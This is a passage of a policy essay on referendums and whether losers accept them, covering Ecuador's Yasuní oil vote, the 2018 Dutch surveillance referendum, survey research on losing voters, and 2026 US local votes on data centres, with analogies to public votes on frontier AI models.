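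After protests, Correa promised a referendum if opponents could collect signatures from 5% of the electorate. Amazon Watch, an organisation that supports indigenous peoples in the region, reported in 2014 that a new collective, Yasunidos, had submitted almost 200,000 more signatures than it needed. The electoral council then rejected so many signatures that no vote took place. Yasunidos litigated for the next eight years, until the electoral tribunal ruled in September 2022 that the authorities had violated the signatories' rights.

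By then, a Yes vote would shut down a working oil field. Yasunidos had written the question before drilling began, when a Yes would have kept the field untouched, according to Primicias' *El Gobierno pide que la consulta popular de Yasunidos se archive*. The government asked the Constitutional Court to shelve the referendum, but the court approved it five to three on 9 May 2023, according to Primicias' *Diez años después, la explotación del Yasuní irá a consulta* (2023).

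Corte Constitucional del Ecuador's *Auto 6-22-CP/23* (2023) records the question as whether the government should keep the block's oil in the ground indefinitely. The question contained no deadline, so the court ruled that if Yes won, the state would have one year from the official result to stop extraction gradually and in an orderly way, and could not sign new contracts to continue it. The state oil company, Petroecuador, thought it would need three years and asked the court to clarify the limit, but Primicias' *Petroecuador necesitaría tres años para cerrar el ITT* reports that the court kept it at one.

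The vote took place on 20 August 2023, alongside a general election, with a turnout of 83%. Yes won 58.9% of the votes cast for either side, a lead of about 1.7 million. Orellana, the province that contains the block, voted No.

### What the government did with the result

The government has never denied that the vote binds it. President Daniel Noboa, who took office in November 2023, at first promised to comply. In May 2024 he set up a committee, named for the "popular will", to carry out the result. On the first anniversary of the vote he asked the Constitutional Court to monitor compliance with its ruling, and invited the judges to visit the block or fly over it (Primicias' *Daniel Noboa pide a la Corte Constitucional que realice seguimiento al dictamen* (2024)).

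Little changed in the oil field. Petroecuador closed the first of 247 wells on 28 August 2024, shortly before the court's one-year deadline. Primicias' *Gobierno cerró el primer pozo del campo ITT este 28 de agosto* (2024) gives a schedule of ten closures in 2024 and then 48 a year until December 2029. The business magazine AméricaEconomía puts the cost of the whole plan at $1.345 billion, with the last phase ending in 2034. The schedule called for 58 closures by the end of 2025, but as of March 2026 Petroecuador had closed only "a handful", according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026), and the environment ministry had acknowledged in August 2025 that the block's environmental licences were still in force.

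The block's average output was 54,446 barrels a day in 2023, 48,240 in 2024 and about 44,000 in 2025. It was still close to 40,000 in June 2026 (Richani, *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*, 2026). Most of the fall is probably due to the field running down rather than to progress in closing it. In December 2023 Petroecuador's interim head expected output to fall to 41,000 barrels a day by the end of August 2024, before the company switched off the pumps (Swissinfo, *Desmontar el Bloque 43 podría costar al menos 1.800 millones de dólares*, 2023).

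Officials first justified the delay by citing the country's security crisis, as Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Officials Ignore Rainforest Protection Referendum* (2025) records, and later cited the damage to the economy. The energy minister also argued that closing wells faster could harm the environment and nearby communities.

The technical argument is weaker than it sounds. Pedro Bermeo Guarderas, a spokesman for Yasunidos, rebutted it in a filing to the Constitutional Court in July 2025. The government's schedule allows 15 days per well, the time a rig needs to plug one permanently, but shutting the valves stops the oil within minutes. Petroecuador itself had told the court in May 2023 that a progressive shutdown would take four months.

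Bermeo also found in Petroecuador's own figures that the company cut the block's output from 51,465 barrels a day to 7,590 within a week in June 2024, when erosion along the Coca river threatened an oil pipeline. By 9 July output was back to 50,860. A temporary stop is different from a safe permanent closure, and plugging nearly 250 wells may take years. But the court's deadline was for ending extraction, and the company had shown that it could nearly do that in seven days.

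### How the campaigners responded

Bermeo's filing was one of several attempts to get a court to enforce the result. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, ruling on a case about the Tagaeri and Taromenane, ordered Ecuador to make sure the referendum took effect. In November 2025 Yasunidos asked the Constitutional Court to enforce the vote, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuadorian Rights Group Files Case to Enforce Amazon Oil Referendum* (2025). Juan Bay, president of the Waorani organisation NAWE, says in Gabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling* (2026) that NAWE has complained to the same court and to the National Assembly. A citizens' committee set up to oversee the closure concluded in 2025 that the government had not complied.

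None of this has stopped the drilling, and the Constitutional Court is also under pressure. Ecuadorinmediato's *Rule of Law Lab de la Facultad de Derecho* summarises a September 2026 study from New York University's law school, which describes a government campaign against the court since August 2025. That month, Noboa led a march against the court's rulings on security laws, where billboards showed the judges' names and faces. The dispute was not about Yasuní, but the court is the body that would have to force the government to act there.

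Meanwhile, the electoral council accused Yasunidos, the collective that had won the referendum, of misreporting campaign donations, by 39 cents according to the collective. ABC Color's *Tribunal electoral de Ecuador rechaza demanda contra Yasunidos por referéndum petrolero* (2026) reports that the council sought fines of up to $35,000 and a four-year loss of political rights for three activists. A judge rejected the case in February 2026. The council appealed, and a higher panel fined two Yasunidos members about $18,000 in total, which Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026) calls harassment of civil society. The Constitutional Court then declined to hear the collective's challenge.

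Yasunidos also says, in Ecuadorinmediato's *YASunidos anuncia que llevará a instancias internacionales sanciones por consulta del Yasuní*, that the electoral tribunal has penalised seven of the nine groups that campaigned in the referendum. If some of those seven campaigned for No, the tribunal may have been applying the accounting rules harshly more than taking revenge. Whatever the motive, the effect on other groups could be much the same. About twenty Ecuadorian organisations told Amnesty International in May 2026 that the sanctions, together with frozen bank accounts, were discouraging human-rights work.

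They have not discouraged the Waorani. In August 2026, on the third anniversary of the vote, a large group marched through the Amazonian city of Puyo to demand the closure of the block (López, 2026, *Bloque 43-ITT*). The government has also announced new oil rounds elsewhere in the Amazon, and seven indigenous peoples of Pastaza province are campaigning against them. They complain that nobody has consulted them, but they also reject any consultation meant to make drilling easier (ABC Color, 2026, *Indígenas presentan documental contra la expansión petrolera en la Amazonía de Ecuador*). Jaskoski found the same kind of boycott in the Andean countries. After watching the state ignore a national vote, the Pastaza peoples have little reason to expect more from a consultation.

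Mobilisation continued after the Ecuadorian vote, as it did after the one in Cajamarca, because the winners still had something to fight. Ecuador therefore provides little evidence for or against the outlet view, which depends on a vote deciding something. Ecuador, like Cajamarca, also lacks a yearly count of protests.

### Who had to act

The Austrian vote is evidence against the objection that a narrow vote can't settle anything. A majority of 30,068 kept a finished power plant shut for more than seven years, despite a petition to open it that gathered 14 times that number of signatures. The vote did not settle what Austrians thought about nuclear power, and a Yes by the same margin might not have settled the dispute over the plant. Opponents would have faced a running reactor, and the people who filled the streets in 1977 could have protested again.

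Ecuador's case suggests that a clear majority is not enough. The Yes side's lead was more than 50 times as large as the lead in Austria, the constitution makes such results binding and immediate, and a court had set a deadline, so a bigger lead would probably not have helped.

On this evidence, I would argue that the main difference is whether the government had to act to carry out the result. Zwentendorf was not operating, so even an unwilling Austrian government could comply with the No vote by doing nothing. Block 43 was already producing oil, so the Yes vote required Ecuador's government to revoke licences, shut wells and find other revenue, and an unwilling government could avoid complying by doing nothing.

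Stopping also cost far more in Ecuador. Austria had spent 5.2 billion schillings on Zwentendorf, about €1.4 billion in today's money, which no decision could recover. By not opening the plant, Austria gave up some return on that spending, but no public budget yet depended on the plant's income. The loss fell on publicly owned utilities, so it was spread across their customers and taxpayers throughout the country.

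Ecuador had invested about $2 billion in Block 43, which was earning the state around $1.2 billion a year. Primicias' *Parar operación petrolera en el Yasuní dejaría un hueco millonario* cites a projection of nearly $8 billion in profits between 2023 and 2055. Petroecuador's estimates of the cost of closing the block have ranged from $654 million to at least $1.8 billion, which suggests that nobody knows the true figure. The government was short of cash and would lose the revenue at once. Delaying the closure mostly affects Waorani and Kichwa villagers, who told Human Rights Watch about polluted rivers and skin rashes. Petroecuador's own records list 29 spills in the block between 2016 and 2024.

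Much of this cost built up while the authorities refused to hold the vote. When Yasunidos handed in its signatures in 2014, the block was not yet producing. A Yes that year would have kept an idle project idle, as the Austrian No did. Whoever controls the timing of a vote can therefore make one answer more expensive by continuing the project in the meantime.

The losers in both countries had lawful ways to try again. Austrian supporters of nuclear power tried openly, with a petition and a vote in parliament, and lost. Noboa could have asked the court for more time or called a second referendum, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Constitutional Court of Ecuador could extend Yasuni exploitation deadline* pointed out. He called national votes on other questions in April 2024 and November 2025 but did not ask about Yasuní in either. Delay gave him most of what a second referendum could have, without the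 risk of losing. By the standard of losers' consent, Kreisky's government accepted defeat, while Noboa's has accepted it formally but delayed acting on it.

A frontier AI model that a company has trained but not released resembles the Zwentendorf plant in that the money has been spent and no users depend on it yet. But the Austrian plant needed a law before it could start, whereas a company generally needs no public permission to release a model, so if officials do nothing after a vote against release, the model comes out. A vote to withdraw a model already in use would be more like the Yasuní vote, since the company would lose income and its customers would lose a tool they rely on. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers much faster than Petroecuador can plug 247 wells, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

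A national vote also applies only within the country that holds it. Austria kept its reactor shut, but its neighbours continued to run theirs, some close enough to worry Austrians. Similarly, a national vote to refuse a frontier model would not stop other countries from deploying it.

The wording of a ballot can partly determine who has to act after the vote. Bermeo notes that under Ecuador's environmental code, revoking the licences is enough to make further extraction unlawful. If the ballot question had revoked them on a fixed date, Petroecuador would have needed a new decision to continue, whereas the voters actually needed one to make it stop. A state company with a friendly government might have kept pumping even then. A private AI developer would have more to fear from operating without a licence, so a vote to require one before release would probably be easier to enforce than a vote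 ordering officials to withdraw a particular model.

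## The Dutch vote on surveillance powers in 2018, and whether losers accept the result

In March 2018 the Dutch voted on a law about bulk interception by the intelligence services. The result only obliged the government to reconsider the law, whereas the votes in Austria and Ecuador were binding. The subject is closer to AI than a mine or a reactor is, because voters had to judge a technical system that works in secret. Researchers also surveyed the same people before and after the vote, which measured losers' consent directly. In the earlier cases it has to be guessed from what the losers did.

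### A petition against a surveillance law

The Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 replaced a law from 2002. The new law's most disputed provision let the civilian and military intelligence services tap cables in bulk. According to voter information from NVVB (2018), an association of municipal registry officials, the services could tap a broad stream of traffic, for instance between a Syrian city and the Netherlands. They needed a specific purpose and prior permission from both the minister and an independent committee. They also had to destroy irrelevant data as soon as possible.

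Opponents called the power a dragnet. One of them, a digital-rights organisation, had fought the law since the first draft in 2015, according to Bits of Freedom's *Intermediate results show majority of Dutch citizens votes against intelligence law* (2018).

The Senate passed the surveillance law in July 2017. Since 2015, Dutch citizens could force an advisory referendum on almost any new law by collecting 10,000 signatures in a first round and 300,000 in a second. Opponents submitted 417,354 second-round signatures in six weeks. The Dutch Electoral Council (2017) checked a random sample of about 4,100 and estimated that 384,126 were valid.

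The vote took place on 21 March 2018, the same day as local elections, which raised turnout considerably, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘No’ vote has narrow lead in security service referendum, turnout over 50%* (2018). The Dutch Electoral Council's *Results of the referendum on the Intelligence and Security Services Act* (2018) gives 49.4% against the law, 46.5% in favour and 4% blank, on a turnout of 51.5%. The No side led by 194,868 votes but fell just short of half of all valid votes. Turnout exceeded the 30% that the referendum law required, so the government had to reconsider the act, but it could keep it unchanged.

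### What the government changed

Sybrand Buma, the leader of the Christian Democrats, had said the previous autumn that the government would ignore a No vote, according to Security Management's *Coalitiepartijen eens over wijziging Wiv*. D66, another party in the four-party coalition, had opposed the law before joining the government. After the vote, Prime Minister Mark Rutte promised to look at the law again, according to DutchNews.nl's *Referendum ‘no’ vote is major headache for Dutch coalition government* (2018).

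He took about two weeks. The Dutch government, in its *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2018), told the Senate on 6 April that the law would take effect on 1 May as planned, with three new policy rules:

- The services had to assess every foreign service they shared data with by the end of 2018, instead of within two years. Until they had assessed a service, they could not give it unexamined data from cables.
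- They had to ask the minister every year for permission to keep bulk data, up to the existing limit of three years.
- They had to use their special powers in as targeted a way as possible, and explain in each request how they would do so.

The ministers also thought it almost out of the question that the services would use bulk interception on traffic within the Netherlands in the next few years, except against cyberattacks. This was hardly a concession, because it followed from a plan already in the law's explanatory notes to open only one interception point a year. The government later put the rules on targeting and on foreign services into an amending bill.

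The bulk power stayed in the law, although five opposition parties voted for a motion to remove it, according to the lower house's record, *Stemmingen moties Uitslag van het referendum over de Wiv* (Tweede Kamer, 2018).

Whether the government ignored the voters depends on what they meant by No. David Korteweg, a researcher at Bits of Freedom, took the result as a demand for a better law. If he was right, the government met a small part of that demand. The five parties took the result as a rejection of the dragnet. A yes-or-no vote on a long law cannot show which reading is right, so the government could choose the one that required smaller concessions. A vote on a whole AI law would have the same weakness, but the result of a vote on one provision, such as a licence for the most capable models, would be harder to reinterpret.

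Voters also couldn't check whether the services kept to the new rules, because they knew which agencies would intercept communications but not whom they would target. The government responded by asking the committee that oversees the services to watch bulk interception closely and report after a year. Voters who set conditions on a frontier model would also depend on inspectors, because they couldn't check whether a company's safeguards worked.

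### The end of the advisory referendum

The surveillance vote was the second and last referendum under the 2015 law, after one on a treaty with Ukraine. NL Times' *Dutch Senate approves scrapping advisory referendum* links the abolition of these referendums to the coalition's 2017 agreement, so the plan came before the vote and was not a punishment for the result.

The Dutch government argued that an advisory vote can alienate voters because it doesn't bind anyone. Its own handling of the surveillance law made this a reasonable worry. But the argument supports making the results binding at least as well as it supports having no votes.

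A foundation called Meer Democratie (More Democracy) went to court over the repeal of the advisory referendum law. A judge in The Hague rejected all its claims on 4 July 2018, according to the Dutch government's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2018). Six days later the Senate approved the repeal by 40 votes to 35 (Eerste Kamer, *Stemming Intrekking Wet raadgevend referendum*, 2018). An article in the repeal act exempts the act from the referendum law, so opponents could not petition for a vote on it (Staatsblad, *Wet van 10 juli 2018 tot intrekking van de Wet raadgevend referendum*, 2018).

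### Populist voters as losers

Politicians often hold referendums to win back people who feel ignored. Werner and Jacobs (2021), in *Are Populists Sore Losers?*, used the surveillance vote to test whether such people accept the result when they lose. They define populist attitudes as the belief that ordinary people should rule, combined with the belief that ordinary people are good and the elite corrupt. Werner and Jacobs expected people with strong populist attitudes to want referendums mainly to get their preferred policies past the elite, and so to be bad losers.

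The researchers used a Dutch panel that recruits its members by random sampling. Their main sample was 666 people who answered both in the two weeks before the vote and in the two and a half weeks after it. Before the vote, respondents reported whether they favoured the law and which side they expected to win, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they supported holding the referendum. Afterwards, they rated how willing they were to accept the result, again on a seven-point scale.

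Losers were less willing than winners to accept the result, as almost every study finds. But among the 339 losers, those with stronger populist attitudes were more willing to accept it, the opposite of what Werner and Jacobs had predicted. People with populist attitudes also supported holding the referendum more, and their support depended less on their opinion of the law. Expecting to win affected their support no more than it affected anyone else's. The finding on acceptance held in a larger sample of 1,322, and among people who cared strongly about the issue.

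Werner and Jacobs conclude that populist citizens support referendums on principle. They caution that they found only correlations, in a single referendum on a topic that was not pressing for most people. The losers in this vote were also people who wanted to keep the law, and those who despised the government may have enjoyed watching it lose. That would look the same in the data as respect for the procedure.

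The losers also gave up very little, since the law took effect anyway. The No voters were the ones with reason to feel cheated, because they won the vote and got only three policy rules. The second survey closed on 8 April, two days after the ministers' letter, so it measured what people thought of the referendum result, not of the government's response to it.

### Fair procedure or favourable outcome

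Political scientists have two main explanations of why people accept a decision. On the procedural account, people care about how the authorities reached it, for example whether everyone had a say and the rules were neutral, so losers who think the process was fair will accept the result. On the outcome account, people mainly care whether they got what they wanted, and their opinion of the process follows from that.

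The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict that people who accept a decision will also call the process fair. Researchers can test them by keeping the procedure the same and changing who wins. If losers then rate the process as less fair than winners do, the outcome must be affecting their judgement. Researchers can also make everyone lose and change the procedure. Only this second test shows whether a vote makes defeat easier to accept, and few researchers have run it.

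People think about outcomes when they ask for a referendum. Werner (2019), in *If I'll win it, I want it*, asked 1,289 Dutch people in 2017 whether they would support binding referendums on ten proposals, including higher taxes on the rich and a ban on cars in town centres. Of these, 832 supported some referendums and opposed others, while 257 never opposed one and 200 never supported one. People tended to be more favourable to a referendum when they liked the proposal or thought that most people agreed. Werner compared each person's answers across proposals, so differences between people in education or trust cannot explain this.

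Her study is about whether people want a vote, and they may still accept a result they did not want. But it is a reason to be cautious about calls to let the public decide on AI. A critic of AI who has seen polls in which most Americans think it is developing too fast has an obvious motive to favour a referendum, and might stop supporting one if the polls changed.

An online experiment that began in Ireland in January 2019 used the first kind of test. The researchers asked 2,146 people to vote in three hypothetical referendums, on the waiting time for divorce, the voting age and a constitutional article about women's place in the home. After each vote, they told participants whether the majority agreed with them. The researchers had assigned these wins and losses at random, which produced eight possible sequences, from three wins to three losses.

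After the first vote, losers were much less willing than winners to accept the decision, by 1.79 points on a seven-point scale. Among people who lost the third vote, those who had also lost earlier votes were less willing to accept the result than those who had not. Satisfaction with referendums as a way of deciding fell with each loss. Trust in politicians and satisfaction with democracy were less affected. Only people who had lost all three votes differed clearly from those who had never lost, and the differences were small. The change in their trust was 0.7 points less favourable on a 40-point scale. Their satisfaction with democracy rose slightly during the experiment, but by 0.26 points less on a 10-point scale than among people who had never lost.

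Each loss also lowered people's ratings of how fair the process was, although the process was the same for everyone. This is good evidence for the outcome account. The same thing happens when the stakes are real, at least in elections. Aarhus University's *Unfair local elections?* compares candidates who had just won or lost a local election. The losers rated its fairness almost half a point lower on a five-point scale, even when compared with winners from their own party.

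The Irish experiment doesn't show that procedure is unimportant, because every participant had a referendum and nobody knows how the losers would have felt if a minister had simply announced the decision. The average fairness rating across all participants was still about 5.5 out of 7. The votes were imaginary and came minutes apart, which could make the effects weaker or stronger than in real life. The people who lost three times were the only ones who never won, so a single win may be what protects trust in the system.

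Residents who lose one vote on a data centre may well accept the result. But people who oppose AI in general could go on to lose votes on the school's AI tutor and then the police force's face recognition, and if the finding on repeated losses is right, by the third defeat they may conclude that the system is against them.

### Evidence from real local votes

Marien and Kern (2018), in *The Winner Takes It All*, came closer to comparing a vote with no vote. They surveyed 1,049 people before and after a local referendum in Belgium, some in the neighbourhood that voted and some in a similar one that did not. Comparing how opinions changed in the two neighbourhoods removes the effect of anything that happened across the whole city.

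The referendum increased political support, but the increase came from the winners. Neither taking part nor thinking the process fair explained it, which again favours the view that support depends on the outcome.

The losers' support did not fall significantly, even though the issue was contentious. This is encouraging, because a procedure only needs to keep losers from turning against the authorities, even if they remain unhappy with the result. But the study can't show that the vote helped, because people in the other neighbourhood had not lost anything. Marien and Kern would have needed a third neighbourhood where the city made an unpopular decision without consulting residents. The referendum also took place in favourable conditions, since it followed protests against a plan and residents helped to draft the options.

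Brummel (2020), in *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’*, found what looks like the opposite in repeated surveys around five referendums in Bavaria, Finland and the Netherlands. Losers' attitudes to referendums worsened in nearly all of them, while there was very little evidence that winners' attitudes improved. But Marien and Kern measured support for the political system, so the two findings could both be right if losers blame the referendum and not the authorities. Brummel's surveys can show that people changed their minds after losing, but not whether they would have accepted the same decision more readily from a parliament.

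Losers may feel this way for a long time. In March 2019 the Finnish municipality of Korsholm, which is mostly Swedish-speaking, voted on a merger with the mostly Finnish-speaking city of Vasa. Voters rejected it by 61.2% to 36.8% on a turnout of 76.4%. The vote was advisory, but the council followed it two weeks later, with 19 of its 43 members voting for the merger. Karv and Strandberg (2023), in *Only losers use excuses?*, surveyed 3,113 residents about 18 months after the referendum. The losers had a lower opinion of referendums than the winners, and wanted a larger majority and a higher turnout before a result should morally bind politicians.

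About 16% of the losers thought that no majority, however large, could bind politicians, and another 24% would have required more than 70% of the vote. So about four in ten did not consider the result binding, even though they had lost by 24 percentage points. Karv and Strandberg emphasize instead that most losers accept a result if it is clear enough.

Karv and Strandberg had no survey from before the vote, so some of the difference may have existed already. The early debate had suggested that most local politicians wanted the merger, so opponents had good reason to like referendums and supporters had good reason not to, whatever the result. This fits another of their findings, which surprised them, that losers who trusted politicians were less favourable to referendums than distrustful losers. Similarly, in the Dutch survey, the less populist losers were less accepting of the result. In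 both places, the losers who minded most seem to have been those who would have been content to let politicians decide.

Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union had worse effects. Karv and Strandberg cite a study in which two-thirds of the losers refused to accept the result. In surveys of a panel of more than 13,000 people, winners and losers disagreed about the fairness of the referendum much more than they did after general elections, and the gap grew with time.

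A study of elections suggests why such a gap might grow. Bäckström, a political scientist at Stockholm University, finds that part of the difference between winners and losers appears as soon as they know the result. The rest develops gradually as voters follow politicians' lead and reason towards conclusions that suit them. If referendums work the same way, what the losing side's leaders say in the following months matters a good deal. In Austria, Kreisky's quick acceptance of the vote on Zwentendorf may have helped his supporters accept it too.

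All these studies surveyed individual voters, so their results can't predict what a company will do when it loses, as one did in Trenton, Ohio, in 2026.

### Votes on things that people think trivial

Citizens chose the law for the Dutch surveillance vote, and the government had no say in the choice. In the Belgian city of Kortrijk, the city government picked the topics itself when it held online referendums between 2019 and 2022 on a monthly car-free Sunday, which of two artworks to put in a square, and stricter fines for littering.

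*Why disillusioned citizens may back referendums in theory but not in practice*, by Van Severen and two colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of more than 700 residents about these votes. Opinion was positive overall, but the people most cynical about politicians were more critical of the referendums and less likely to have voted. In a separate survey of 2,205 people across Flanders, cynical respondents had been more supportive than others of binding referendums in principle.

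Part of the explanation is that the cynics thought the topics unimportant. Van Severen suggests that people who distrust politicians suspect them of putting harmless questions to a vote and keeping the important ones for themselves. The survey cannot prove this, because residents were recalling votes from one to four years earlier, and someone who didn't vote may decide afterwards that the topic was trivial. The survey also didn't include a vote on an important topic for comparison.

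The Dutch survey comes closest to such a comparison, and it found that people with populist attitudes supported the referendum more than others did. The two groups are not identical and the surveys asked different questions, but the contrast supports Van Severen's advice to let citizens choose the topics. If a council let residents vote on the name of the town hall's chatbot but decided by itself whether to approve a data centre, it would probably annoy the people it most wanted to win over.

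### An AI tool meant to make losing easier

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, rarer kind of test, in which everyone loses and the procedure varies. The experiment tested whether AI could help losers accept decisions unrelated to AI by letting them hear from the people who outvoted them.

The study recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring decisions, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. Each participant then learned that the decision had gone against them.

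The experiment randomly assigned about half the participants to talk first with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. It also randomly assigned about half of all participants to see a chart after voting, which placed other participants by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the chart had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read about each person's experiences and hear clips of their voice. This made four groups of 42 to 48 people, one of which got neither the interview nor the chart.

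The display raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77, both large effects. It raised their willingness to comply by less than half as much (0.34), a result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It did not change what they thought of the proposals.

The interview made people feel more heard but had little other effect. Among people who had done it, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so took defeat harder. If so, a public consultation that demands a lot of its participants and then decides against them could leave them angrier than a short one would.

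This is the best evidence here for the procedural account, since all the participants lost and those with a better process trusted the decision more. But the comparison was with almost no process. People in the most basic group voted and then learned that they had lost, without seeing a count. One of them told the researchers that a percentage would have made the result more believable, so a plain table of votes might have achieved much of what the display did. The groups were also small, and the decisions, such as whether to have a $30 minimum wage, had no consequences for anyone.

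The experiment also shows how such a tool could mislead people. The researchers chose which profiles to show so that the crowd always seemed to disagree with the participant. The outcome was fixed in advance, yet the display still made people trust it more. A government or an AI company could use such a display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. Some participants worried about this in interviews afterwards. They compared the tool with local elections, where officials count the votes in public and people know who those officials are.

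## Trenton, Ohio: a 2026 vote against large data centres and the dispute that followed

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. One of those wins was in Trenton, a city of about 15,000 people in southwest Ohio. The main loser there was a property company, which had no vote and sued the city nine days later. Trenton therefore shows how a company behaves when the public decides against it, which the surveys of Dutch and Finnish voters could not show.

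### Forty wins out of forty-one

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, keeps a widely quoted count of local ballot measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the 40 results by type.

| What the measure did | Number | Voters' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 | Approved |
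| Banned large data centres, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Approved |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Set zoning rules for unincorporated areas | 2 | Approved |
| Declared opposition, without binding force | 2 | Approved |
| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Declared support, without binding force | 7 | Rejected |
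| Rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio | 4 | Rejected |
| Opened land in Boulder City, Nevada, to data centres | 1 | Rejected |
| Upheld a village's terms with a developer in Ashville, Ohio | 1 | Rejected |

The total overstates the number of separate, binding decisions. Nine of the 40 measures were advisory, and the four in Wilmington concerned land beside a single proposed campus. Opponents of data centres won both when they needed a Yes vote and when they needed a No, so a habit of voting No to anything new can't explain the pattern.

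Opponents of data centres had won all six measures earlier in the year, and their only loss in November was in Harwood, North Dakota. They lost two more votes on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). That brought the year's total by 5 December to 49 measures, with 46 going against data centres and three in favour. McCauley lists two more for later in the month: a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and a ban on large sites in Mandan, North Dakota.

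Other counts of the November votes differ. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 measures, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 results for restriction and one against. Both rely on the polling firm Redbud Consulting's tracker, which includes voter-approval rules "written to stop a data center". Deciding which rules qualify means guessing at the drafters' motives, since some of these rules also cover other large projects. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a citywide vote on any development of 50 acres or more. Borderline cases like this probably account for much of the difference between the counts.

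Trackers also have to choose what to count. *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, from the Cincinnati public radio station WVXU, lists 21 measures in 18 communities, plus four recall elections. Sources also differ on which measures are bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) includes the Ohio cities of Piqua and Urbana among the places that approved outright bans, but WVXU gives limits of 25 megawatts for Piqua and 7.5 megawatts for Urbana.

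Seven of Ohio's eleven bans apply to data centres above 25 megawatts. The National Law Review says this threshold roughly separates what the public regards as a normal data centre from a "hyperscale" campus, which uses far more power. Critics say the threshold has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure.

All these counts leave out disputes that never reached a ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several from the spring. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on a tax incentive. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the properties. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed the ordinance that petitioners wanted to overturn, which left it free to pass another without waiting for a vote.

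### How the question reached Trenton's ballot

Prologis, a San Francisco company that owns industrial property in 20 countries, agreed in April 2024 to buy 141 acres from the city of Trenton for about $7.7 million. The agreement already specified a data centre of about a million square feet, according to WCPO's *1 million-square-foot data center proposed across 141 acres in Trenton*. In March 2025 the city's planning commission changed three zoning ordinances to allow data centres, at a Prologis representative's request. When the sale closed in October, a Prologis spokeswoman would not confirm the plan, and nobody had named the company that would use the building.

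On 16 December 2025 the city issued a zoning certificate for the development, known as Project Mila. Some residents were by then asking for a public vote. In the Journal-News article *Could a data center in Trenton be put to a public vote?*, the city's attorney, Nick Ziepfel, called this "highly unlikely" because approving a data centre was an administrative decision. American courts often distinguish between legislative and administrative decisions, so voters may be able to change the general rules but usually can't vote on how officials apply them to one project.

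The 2025 zoning change was legislation, and Trenton's charter allows referendums on ordinances that the council adopts, so residents could perhaps have forced a vote then. But few knew that a data centre was planned. Even late that year Barry Blankenship, who led the opposition, found that most people in his part of town had never heard of it. The council had also passed a "do not knock" ordinance, so his group had to file papers with the city before it could go door to door to ask people what they thought.

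Opponents in Wilmington moved faster. The city rezoned four parcels for a data centre in February 2026, and by 20 March opponents had filed 1,529 signatures against the rezoning. In November, at least 79% of voters voted to reverse each of the four changes.

A neighbour appealed against Project Mila's site plan in April 2026 and lost in June. Meanwhile Blankenship's group, Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance (WATER), collected signatures for a city charter amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts, a tenth of Project Mila's planned demand of 250 megawatts. Ziepfel's objection did not apply to an amendment, which is legislation, but the residents were trying to change the rules after the city had approved the project.

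The residents filed the petition on 8 July. The charter requires signatures from 10% of the city's "electors", and the Ohio Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026) describes how the two sides interpreted that word. The council counted all 8,197 registered voters, which meant the petition needed 820 signatures. The residents counted only the 1,277 people who had voted in the last municipal election, which meant it needed 128. The petition had 336 valid signatures. The council rejected it on 3 August. The vote was four to three, according to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station.

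The residents took the case to the Ohio Supreme Court. The court let the company building Project Mila join on the council's side after the company argued that it had to protect a $38 million investment (Beasley, 2026, *Court allows construction company to argue for data center*). The company and the council asked the justices to overturn a 1996 precedent that supported the residents' reading. The court refused, and on 1 September it ruled that the council had "disregarded applicable law" and ordered a special election within 60 to 120 days. The council then scheduled the vote for the same day as the midterms (WVXU, 2026, *Proposed Trenton data center ban will be on Nov. 3 ballot*).

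The court's reading makes it very easy to force a vote in a city where few people vote in local elections. The 128 signatures were 1.6% of Trenton's registered voters, whereas the committee in Cajamarca had needed about 10% of eligible voters. The petition only put the question to the whole electorate, though a developer might reasonably complain that so few people can put a large investment at risk.

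Petitioners can still lose on a technicality. WYSO's *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026) reports that on 18 September six of the seven justices kept a separate Wilmington proposal, for stricter zoning rules, off the ballot. One clause would have let people sue data centres over zoning violations, which a city has no power to authorise. The proposal also provided for the removal of any unlawful part, but the majority did not discuss this.

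### What the city offered for a No

The council had financial reasons to want the project. In July it approved a 15-year tax break that would cut the taxable value of the buildings from $233 million to about $58 million. Even with the tax break, the city's finance director expected about $1.3 million a year in property taxes, with $824,000 going to the schools and $513,000 to the city, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). After the tax break ended, the schools would receive $3 million a year and the city $1.87 million. The city manager expected 100 to 150 permanent jobs.

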